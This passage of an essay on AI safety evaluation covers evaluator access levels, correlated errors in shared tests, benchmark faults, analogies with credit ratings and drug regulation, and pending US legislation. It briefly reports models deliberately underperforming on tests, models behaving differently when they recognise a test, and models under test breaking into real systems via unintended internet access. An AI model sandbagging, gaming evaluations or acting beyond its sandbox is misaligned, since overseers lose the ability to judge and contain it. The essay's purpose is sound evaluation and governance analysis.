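Supporters of outside assessment can reply that Northgate has local knowledge but also wants to sell Kestrel, so an independent evaluator with the same information might judge it more honestly. How far the evaluator could take over the judgement would then depend on what Northgate lets it see.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. Each level includes the access from the one before:

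| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers, including from versions without refusals, and the model's written reasoning | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability of each possible output | Full access to the model's internal calculations, with the ability to change them |
| The company's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
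| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What evaluators can conclude | Whether there are obvious dangers | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well safeguards hold | Probably the most accurate estimate, including skills that prompts alone don't bring out |

Below AL1, evaluators get no access before release and have to test the commercial product. Its refusals and usage limits can hide what the model can do, and any warning comes too late to affect the release.

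Moving from AL1 to AL2 can help a lot even with a simple question. If Kestrel gives a dangerous correct answer 3% of the time, an evaluator at AL1 who asks 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator at AL2 can read the probability of a short answer directly, and would find the 3% immediately. Training on the evaluator's own data can also bring out skills that the model has but doesn't normally use. In the earlier calculation, changes like these could raise a tester's chance of finding a dangerous skill from 60% to 90%, which would mainly make all-clears more trustworthy.

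AL3 also helps with models that deliberately do badly on a test. Researchers have used this kind of access to find hidden capabilities in models with public weights, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a small update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a large jump in capabilities. They suggest AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. If Northgate replaced its own assessment with someone else's, its release decisions would depend on that assessment, so the outside evaluators would need AL3 access, which outsiders had not yet had to a closed model.

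Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of a model's outputs may be able to work out details of its design, and one who tests safeguards learns how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled access and legal agreements, and that AL2 is already achievable. They based the levels on public information, so companies may sometimes give evaluators more access than they disclose.

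In practice, evaluators often have little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to five working days for its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra but got four. It reduced the scope of its work to fit. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, evaluators often need at least 20 working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo blames the companies' bargaining power, since no law requires them to admit evaluators on particular terms.

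An outside evaluator's independence is also limited. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could use the model without its usual restrictions and read its raw reasoning, which is close to the model access in AL1. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. NPR adds that METR has acknowledged an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, because it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. Northgate's bias towards releasing Kestrel is probably stronger, but handing the judgement to an evaluator would not free it from commercial pressure.

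### The best case for relying on others

Replacing a developer's own assessment with a shared one makes most sense when the developer is small and its model is fairly weak. A company with twelve employees, for example, might have no virologist and nobody with the security clearance to read classified material about weapons. If it wrote its own biology test, it might well test the wrong things. Its staff would do better to trust a government institute than themselves.

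The averaging formula for combining two estimates supports this. If Larkhill's own estimate of Wren's risk is 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and the institute's is 20 with a standard deviation of 10, the institute's estimate should get a weight of 0.9, and Larkhill should settle on 24. The whole 36-point move towards the institute's estimate would be justified, though an observer might suspect anchoring.

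Larkhill may not need the institute to test Wren. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers of models behind the frontier can usually show that a new model is below a capability threshold by comparing it with models that others have already assessed. Wren can be about as capable as an assessed model if specific safeguards have made that model safe and Larkhill adopts similar ones.

European rules place the heaviest duties on a few large companies for similar reasons. According to *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow its rules on systemic risk. A company like Larkhill would probably not be among them.

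Larkhill would still have some work to do, but most of it needs no virologist. It would have to run the comparison tests with the same prompts and tools that the other developer used, since companies often run and score the same benchmark differently. It would have to check that Wren's low scores don't come from refusals and that the answers weren't in Wren's training data. It would also have to require a wide margin between the two models' scores, because ordinary measurement errors could change the conclusion if Wren scored 57% and the reference model 60%, but not if Wren scored 30%.

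General comparisons can also miss a narrow strength. If Larkhill trained Wren on thousands of virology papers, Wren might score well below the reference model on mathematics and general science but still be better at virology, the subject that matters here. A general comparison could also miss a new kind of ability, such as interpreting photographs of laboratory work. In either case, the old assessment would no longer cover Wren, and Larkhill would need an expert to examine it directly.

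Publishing the weights would weaken the case further, because anyone who downloaded Wren could train it on virology papers. An outside assessment would then have to include that kind of training, and comparing Wren with a model that other companies offer only through an API would not be enough. Larkhill could rely on the institute for the biology, but before testing began it would have to tell the institute how it planned to release the model.

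## What happens when everyone relies on the same test and it is wrong?

Larkhill had good reasons to trust a government institute more than its own small staff. If every developer does the same, one mistake at the institute can mislead all of them at once, though this does not necessarily make a disaster more likely.

### Three developers, with three tests or one

Suppose Northgate and two rivals have each trained a model with the same dangerous skill, and each will release its model if a test finds nothing. Each test has a 10% chance of missing the skill. If the three companies use different tests with independent errors, the chance that all three tests miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If they all use one common test, it either catches all three models or misses all three, so the chance of releasing all three and the chance of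 releasing at least one are both 10%.

The common test makes it a hundred times more likely that all three models get through. But if one dangerous model is enough for an attack on the hospital, the chance that at least one gets through matters more, and the common test lowers that from 27.1% to 10%. The average number of dangerous releases is 0.3 either way. Correlated errors just make those releases more likely to happen together, which increases the expected harm if three dangerous models at once cause more than three times the harm of one.

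Developers who share a test lose a way to discover its errors. When the tests are independent and Northgate's misses the skill, there is a 99% chance that at least one rival's test finds it. If the companies compare results, Northgate has a reason to look again before it releases Kestrel. With a common test, all three get the same reassuring answer, and they may mistake that single result for three independent confirmations.

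Independent tests therefore protect the public only if developers compare their results and act on disagreements. Three companies that keep their scores private and each trust their own test run the full 27.1% risk. If all three hold back their models whenever any test gives a warning, they cut the risk to 0.1% but also hold back harmless models more often. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, at least one of three independent tests would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time.

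Real tests often fall between these extremes, because developers borrow some items and write others. Suppose the borrowed items have a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes all three tests miss the skill, and each company's own mistakes raise its total miss rate to 10%. The second row of the table shows the result.

| | At least one dangerous model passes | All three pass | The tests disagree |
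|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests, each missing 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Partly shared tests, each missing 10% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| One common test, missing 10% | 10% | 10% | Never |
| One common test, missing 2% | 2% | 2% | Never |

Sharing half of the errors makes it about fifty times likelier that all three models pass.

A common test might also be better than any test that one company could write, because the developers could pool their money and specialists. If the common test misses 2% of dangers, three separate tests would each need a miss rate below about 0.7% to match it at stopping every dangerous release. But if the companies compare results and act on every warning, three independent tests that each miss 27% of dangers would do about as well, since 0.27³ is roughly 2%. A good common test therefore helps most when developers won't or can't share their results.

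The table covers only one round of releases. If the shared test fails to detect skill at some kind of attack, it will probably miss that skill in next year's models too. The skill will go undetected until someone looks for it in another way.

### When a more accurate shared ranking lowers quality

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this can lower the average quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each decision-maker used before. This can happen even in normal times, whereas critics of algorithmic monoculture had mostly feared a sudden shock, like a disease that destroys a region's only crop.

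In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas using its own recruiters would get it their first choice among the remaining candidates. Under several standard models of ranking errors, the second firm does better with its recruiters' ranking than with the algorithm's, even when the two are equally accurate, because the first firm has already hired the algorithm's top choice.

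For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. In one of these standard models, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose also that recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm then hires someone worth 62.1 on average if both use recruiters, and 61.8 if both use the algorithm. If only one firm went back to its recruiters, it would get 61.4, so both stay with the algorithm and are slightly worse off than before it existed.

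The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small, about 4% in one and a fraction of a percent in another. The effect disappears in some ranking models. With one kind of error and fifteen candidates, the second firm does better using the shared ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

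The analogy with AI testing fails because developers don't compete for models the way the two firms compete for people. The firms' loss arises because one firm's hire leaves the other with a worse choice. When Northgate tests Kestrel, its rivals still have their own models and can test them as well as before. Without that competition, a more accurate common test improves each developer's decision, as in the last row of the table. The stakes also differ, since the firms lose a little quality on average, whereas a single dangerous release could be a catastrophe.

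Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that people may not notice the damage from monoculture while it is happening, because no sudden failure draws attention to it. Developers who share a faulty test could likewise go years without noticing the problem if no attacker happened to exploit what the test had missed.

### How common tests go wrong

In the summer of 2026, two organisations reported faults in large parts of widely used coding and mathematics tests. These are not dangerous-capability evaluations, but scores on such tests can still affect safety decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that accurate capability measurements matter for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework.

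OpenAI's July audit examined SWE-bench Pro, a test in which a model changes real software projects and hidden checks grade its code. OpenAI had recommended this test in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the earlier test "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its tasks had leaked into models' training data. In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole test was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

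The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tasks reject a correct solution because the hidden checks require details that the instructions never mention. Others accept an incomplete solution because the checks cover too little. In a test of hacking skills, rejecting correct solutions would be the more dangerous fault, since it makes a capable model look harmless.

It is hard to tell which kind had the larger effect on SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed enough of the broken ones to add at least ten points. Copying may explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records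 of past changes.

The mathematics test was FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that models' scores rose across the board but their ranking stayed similar. Anyone who had only compared models with one another would have seen little sign of a problem.

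A safety threshold is more vulnerable to an error in a shared test than a ranking is. Suppose a shared hacking test wrongly rejects correct solutions to one task in five. Northgate's model, Kestrel, can solve 60% of the tasks and a rival's model can solve 70%, but they score 48% and 56%. The rival's model still leads by a plausible margin, but Kestrel now falls below Northgate's 50% warning level, and Northgate has no reason to suspect the test.

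These audits don't show how many errors dangerous-capability tests contain. The tests' publishers often have to keep the questions secret, which gives outsiders fewer chances to spot mistakes. Wide use probably helped expose the faults in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, because it made the effort of an audit worthwhile. A private test with the same faults might never be audited. Even widely used tests aren't always corrected quickly. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an individual's audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and says that a report to the test's maintainers got no reply.

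Even a sound test becomes less reliable with use, because once its questions leak, a model can repeat a solution from memory. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a hidden software flaw. If the flaw and its solution were in the training data, the test no longer measures whether the model can discover new flaws. The score will usually be too high, so the immediate result is a false alarm. Gekker and colleagues worry that people will lose trust in tests that are too strict and may then ignore a warning about a real danger.

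A common test can also become saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher, as may have happened with the easier version of the virology test. This can affect the whole industry at about the same time, and developers that have let their own tests lapse will have no replacement.

Developers might also train towards the test, since a low score is more convenient for them on a dangerous-capability evaluation, unlike on an ordinary benchmark. Northgate could train Kestrel to refuse the 40 known tasks. Its score would collapse, but a gang with slightly different requests would get as much help as before. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time so that developers have less opportunity to game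 them. Equal access matters too. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That isn't evidence of cheating, but developers have less reason to accept a common test if a rival has seen more of it.

A model might recognise a test and behave differently than it would with a real user. A shared test could be easier to recognise if it kept the same names, files and layout for years, because descriptions of it would end up in every developer's training data. If models then refused to carry out attacks in the test but not elsewhere, several companies would get the same false reassurance.

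### One contractor, four developers

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, which unintentionally gave models internet access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

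The public learned about this slowly. The incidents happened in May, and Irregular, the contractor, told the developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to tell him whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google confirmed its own case in September.

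The four announcements all stemmed from one setup error, so they were not independent signs that developers were losing control of their models. Constantin makes the same point when she calls the episode largely a matter of managing a supplier.

The incidents were failures to contain the models, so they don't show that Irregular's tests gave wrong results. They do show that developers can depend on the same supplier even when each commissions its own evaluation, and there may be few alternatives. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes Irregular as one of a small number of specialised suppliers, with about 35 employees, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are still working with it.

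A common supplier also has advantages once something has gone wrong. Irregular could disable the scenario for everyone, and Meta learned about its own case from Irregular. Pooled records make rare faults easier to find, too. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, a developer with 3,000 simulations would have about a 26% chance of having at least one incident in its records, while four such developers together would have about a 70% chance. Someone would still have to notice an incident among thousands of similar simulated attacks.

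If an evaluator discovers an error after testing, its clients can tell which old results to doubt only if the evaluator knows which tests were affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary written after the incidents, asks whether an evaluator that finds a configuration error three months later could tell a client which of its runs used the faulty setup.

### What credit ratings did to banks' own judgement

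Credit ratings are a documented case of what can happen when many buyers rely on the same assessments for decades. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, expressed as a grade such as AAA. Cohere's chief executive cited the official status of three rating firms as a warning about who writes AI standards. The history of how buyers used the ratings is more relevant to whether a shared assessment weakens its users' own judgement.

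*Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* (Mollengarden, 2018) recounts that American regulators first referred to credit ratings in their rules after the 1929 stock market crash. The regulators wanted to steer small savers towards stable institutions and to restrict what some institutions could invest in. Over time, regulators wrote particular rating levels into more rules, and investors wrote them into their own policies. International banking standards also let some banks use the ratings of their assets to calculate how much capital they had to hold.

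The rating agencies, which earned most of their income from the companies whose securities they rated, gave mortgage-backed securities ratings that were far too high. These securities often bundled thousands of loans, so even large institutions could find them hard to assess. When the agencies corrected their ratings, they downgraded a great many securities at once. According to a 2011 US Senate staff report, these sudden downgrades were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the financial crisis.

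A fixed rating threshold can turn such a correction into a crisis, which regulators call a cliff effect. Suppose a hundred funds hold the same security and are allowed to hold only AAA securities. If an agency lowers its rating by one grade, all hundred have to sell it, even if the risk has risen only slightly. The price then falls, and other holders lose money too.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, responded in October 2010 with its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (CRA means credit rating agency). The principles (FSB, 2010) attribute cliff effects and herding, in which many institutions act alike, to the "hard wiring" of ratings into rules. In its press release, the FSB (2010) added that the official "seal of approval" had contributed to reducing banks' and investors' ability to assess credit risk themselves. This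 is probably the closest precedent for the worry that a shared AI evaluation could weaken developers' own testing. However, this was the FSB's judgement as a regulatory body, and the principles do not measure how much ability the banks had lost.

The FSB accepted ratings as one input to a bank's own judgement and as a useful service to smaller investors. It said large banks should assess the credit risk of everything they hold, while smaller ones could concentrate on the investments that might seriously affect them. It also asked supervisors to watch for banks that rated their own assets too favourably, since banks, like rating agencies, have reasons to prefer generous estimates.

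Congress had already chosen a blunter rule in the Dodd–Frank Act, the American financial reform of July 2010. Section 939A required federal agencies to remove every reference to credit ratings from their regulations and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reports that this requirement delayed American adoption of international capital rules that relied on ratings. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) describes how hard it was to find a valid alternative that everyone would accept.

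Mollengarden thinks Congress drew the wrong conclusion from its own diagnosis. If investors relied on ratings too much, some smaller amount of reliance must have been right, yet Congress banned every reference to them. He compares this to fighting obesity by making everyone stop eating. He thinks the section probably made the rules vaguer and more expensive to follow without making regulators or investors much less dependent on ratings. The FSB's principles also took time to implement, and in October 2012 it published a roadmap to speed this up. Mollengarden and De Pascalis analyse the law and don't measure how investors behaved before and after the reform, so their work is better evidence that the rules were hard to replace than that reliance stayed the same.

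AI testing differs from this case in several ways, some of which make common reliance less dangerous. Most shared AI evaluations are voluntary, and few safety frameworks tie a decision to a particular public score. A developer also has full access to its own model, whereas investors sometimes had less information about a borrower than the agency did, so Northgate is better placed than a small investor to check an outside assessment. Correcting an AI test would not set off forced sales either. If an institute found that it had underestimated the dangerous capabilities of a hundred models, their developers might all restrict them in the same week, which would be hard on customers but would not make the models more dangerous.

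A bad AI test could also go undetected for longer than a bad credit rating, because borrowers default often enough for investors to compare ratings with what happened later, while catastrophic misuse of AI is rare. Northgate also has less reason to check a test than those investors had to check ratings. They lost their own money when they trusted a wrong rating, and many trusted it anyway. If Northgate trusts a wrong test, much of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients.

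## How can a developer use a shared baseline and keep its own judgement?

After the financial crisis, regulators asked large banks to treat credit ratings as one input to their own judgement. A developer can treat a shared evaluation the same way, but it has to form and write down its own judgement before the people who assess the risk see the official number.

### Estimate first, then look

Suppose a government institute is about to report on Northgate's model, Kestrel. Northgate could handle the report like this:

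1. Before the report arrives, Northgate writes down the exact question, including the planned release conditions. It picks reviewers who have read its own test results but know nothing of the institute's.
2. Each reviewer works alone and records a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The average of the best guesses is Northgate's local estimate, and the ranges show how uncertain it is.
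3. Northgate opens the shared result together with the description of how the institute ran the test, and calculates how much weight the result deserves.
4. Each reviewer writes down why the shared result might be wrong, and why their own estimate might be. The group discusses these reasons, and then everyone revises privately and in writing.
5. If the revised estimate differs from the calculated one, in either direction, the group has to give a reason that someone else could check.
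6. Northgate names the evidence that would make it reverse its decision.

Step 1 is easy when the institute is testing Northgate's own model, because the team can file its estimates on the day it hands the model over. It is much harder when the result concerns a rival's model and has been in the news for a week. Northgate then has to find reviewers who haven't seen the result, or accept that the result has already partly shaped its local estimate and give the shared result less weight to avoid counting it twice.

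A written first estimate can also become something people defend. That is why step 4 asks for reasons against both numbers.

### How well do these steps work?

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in an AI company, but researchers have tested parts of it elsewhere. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried something close to step 4 in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). An experimenter posing as a customer took a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought it was worth 2,800 marks and others 5,000, then asked for their valuation. Before asking half of each group for a valuation, he mentioned that a friend disagreed with his figure and asked what arguments there might be against it.

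The average valuations in the two groups differed by about 1,000 marks without that question and by about 350 with it, so the anchoring index fell from roughly 0.47 to 0.16. Psychologists call this technique considering the opposite, and here it weakened anchoring but didn't remove it. The reduction fits the selective-recall explanation of anchoring, since someone who has to list a car's faults will have them in mind when naming a price.

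Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. People who had to list ten ways events could have turned out differently found the task hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. Northgate should probably ask its reviewers for two or three good objections instead of a long list.

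The order of the steps comes mostly from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a method for getting estimates from groups of experts. Each expert first gives a range and a best guess alone. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them and answer again in private, and a coordinator averages the second answers. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored their answers after the events had happened. The pooled answers almost always scored better than individual ones, and second-round answers scored better than first-round ones.

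The discussion seems to help because people exchange reasons and clear up misunderstandings about the question. Merely seeing other people's numbers can do harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed students one another's estimates of factual quantities. The estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident.

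The reef study measured accuracy and didn't test whether the protocol protected people from the influence of a planted official figure. The researchers could also score every answer within months. Northgate will hardly ever learn whether 40 or 60 was the right estimate of Kestrel's risk, so its reviewers can't improve through feedback in the same way. A company can also go through all six steps as a formality, with reviewers who know which answer their managers want.

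### One decision on paper

Here is what Northgate's record might look like, with invented numbers.

| Entry | What Northgate writes |
|---|---|
| Question | How risky is Kestrel, from 0 to 100, as a public service with its current safeguards? Above 50, it needs stronger ones. |
| Separate estimates, 2 March | 30, 38, 45 and 55. Average 42, standard deviation 12. |
| Shared result, opened 9 March | 70, standard deviation 16. |
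| Calculated estimate | 52 |
| Private revisions, 11 March | 40, 44, 48 and 56. Average 47. |
| Reason for the gap | The institute gave Kestrel a tool for running code that customers won't get. |
| Check of that reason | On ten tasks that used the tool, Kestrel solved 7 with it and 6 without it. |
| Decision, 13 March | Adopt 52 and add stronger safeguards. |
| What would reverse it | The institute withdraws its result, or a new independent test as precise as Northgate's own gives 46 or less. |

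The standard deviation of 12 comes from the reviewers' ranges. For example, if a reviewer is 80% sure that the answer lies between 27 and 57, the standard deviation is about 12. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the shared result should get a weight of 12² / (12² + 16²) = 0.36, and the calculated estimate is 42 + 0.36 × 28, or about 52.

The reviewers moved only five points, a weight of 0.18. Their reason was plausible, but it also happened to keep Kestrel below the limit. Having to record it made them check it, and they found that the tool made little difference. Ten tasks can't rule out a modest effect, but anyone departing from the calculation should have to produce the evidence. The same rule would apply if the reviewers had jumped to 60. The decision would have been the same, but the record would show that they had given the shared result almost twice the weight it deserved.

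Recording a range also shows that the rule may be poor. An estimate of 42 with a standard deviation of 12 means a 25% chance that the true risk is above 50. The shared result raises that chance to about 59%. If Northgate's framework required stronger safeguards whenever the chance exceeded 20%, the team would have added them on 2 March, before anyone had seen the institute's result.

### What the publisher can do

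The body that publishes a shared result can make this work much easier. If Kestrel takes over a simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, the institute could report that the true success rate may lie anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It could also report the harness, the token budget, how it treated refusals and how many hours its staff spent on elicitation, most of which the STREAM checklist already asks for. Without these details, a developer can't estimate the standard deviation of the shared result and has to guess in step 3. But nobody has shown that ranges reduce anchoring among safety staff, and readers may anchor on one end of the range instead.

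A publisher can also separate its measurements from its verdict. "3 of 10 runs" is a measurement, while "safe for general release" is a verdict that depends on safeguards and customers. The institute's experts may well interpret the result better than most readers, so they should still share their interpretation. They could publish it in a separate document, or send it to the developer only after the developer has filed its own estimate.

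When a score is low, the report should list what might have raised it, such as a larger budget or further training. Any requirement in a report should be presented as a minimum, along with the circumstances in which a developer needs to do more, for instance if it plans to publish the weights.

The American government has planned a much less open baseline. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). There are good reasons to hide the details of such a test from attackers. But a developer that learns only that its model fell below a secret threshold doesn't know how close the model came or how hard the testers tried, so it can't judge how much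 weight to give the result.

### Two working models from medicine

Drug regulators have used one another's assessments for years while still making their own decisions. The World Health Organization's guidance on this practice, *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when reaching one's own decision. The relying authority remains independent, and is responsible and accountable for what it decides. The guidance distinguishes reliance from recognition, which means accepting another authority's decision itself, usually on a formal legal basis.

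A small country's regulator can therefore accept a larger agency's analysis of a clinical trial instead of repeating it. It still has to confirm that the product on its own market is essentially the same as the one the agency assessed, and that local conditions don't change the conclusion. A vaccine that needs constant refrigeration, for example, may be a poor choice in a country with unreliable electricity. Northgate would have to make the same two checks on any shared evaluation. The first is harder for AI models than for drugs because a rival's model is never the same product, as the European Union's provision on "similarly safe" models shows.

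The European Union divides the work differently when countries decide which new treatments to pay for. Since January 2025, under its regulation on health technology assessment, national bodies have jointly assessed the clinical evidence on new cancer medicines and on advanced treatments such as gene therapies. A joint report covers how well a treatment works compared with the alternatives, and how certain the evidence is. The regulation bars judgements of the treatment's overall value from the report. Each country makes that judgement itself and decides what it will pay, so two countries can agree that a drug extends life by three months but disagree about whether to buy it.

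Countries also use different existing treatments, so one comparison would not suit them all. Before the joint assessment, they say which patients, alternatives and outcomes matter to them, and the assessment tries to cover these needs. Before designing a test, an AI institute could similarly ask developers and governments which attackers and release conditions matter to them.

National bodies must give the joint report due consideration and state how they used it, but AI developers have no such duty. If each developer had to file a short account of how it used a shared result in its decision, researchers would soon have the evidence they now lack on the influence of shared results.

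Both arrangements assume that the final decision-maker has no product to sell. A health ministry gains nothing from approving a bad drug, whereas Northgate earns money from releasing Kestrel. A developer that keeps its own judgement therefore also needs someone who can examine that judgement.

### Who answers for the decision?

As of early December 2026, American law mostly leaves the release decision, and responsibility for it, with the developer. Under the June order, a developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. Taking part is voluntary, and developers remain free to release their models.

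The White House accord adds people who check the developer's work, but the developer chooses them. The six signatories have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. CNA reports that each company will also aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord is a single page of voluntary commitments. It does not specify how outside reviews should work, so auditors at different companies may look for quite different things.

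Illinois has made auditing a legal duty. The state passed a frontier model safety bill shortly before members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes. An audit duty requires a company to show its reasoning to an outsider, and a record like Northgate's would give the auditor something specific to check. But the company still makes the decision that the auditor reviews, and is accountable for it.

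Three federal bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

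| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every release of an advanced model needs |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, though without binding federal safety standards |
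| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |

Under the SAFE and MONITOR proposals, a model would need to satisfy the government as well as its developer. That protects the public from a developer that convinces itself the risk is low. But the developer could also use official approval to deflect blame, and would have a reason to stop testing once it had that approval. The SAFE draft addresses this partly by making developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. If that applies even to a model that has passed the government's tests, Northgate would still have a financial reason to look for dangers the tests had missed.

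The FRONTIER Act leaves more to judgement. In the July version, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the assessment covers a developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring, and whether these reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer could not pass on a test score alone. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one test method in law. Competing methods would make it less likely that every developer misses the same danger. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, as critics say credit rating agencies did. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, but that rule alone wouldn't stop a company from switching to a more lenient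 evaluator the next year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let a developer decide whether to release its own seriously threatening model. The group also warned that the bill would override state laws immediately, although a market of private verifiers would take years to develop. The three December proposals partly address these objections, since none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some, including California's. It would also require evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

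None of these proposals is close to taking effect. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and most of the SAFE draft would apply only after 18 months. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government after the midterm elections to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Verifiers would also need suitable methods, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in a blueprint for a federal framework relied on methods that do not yet exist.

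Finding a problem also doesn't ensure that the developer fixes it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes when models fail. A developer could partly do this itself by committing in advance to what it will do if an auditor rejects one of its reasons. Northgate, for example, would go back to the calculated 52.

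### What may evaluators publish?

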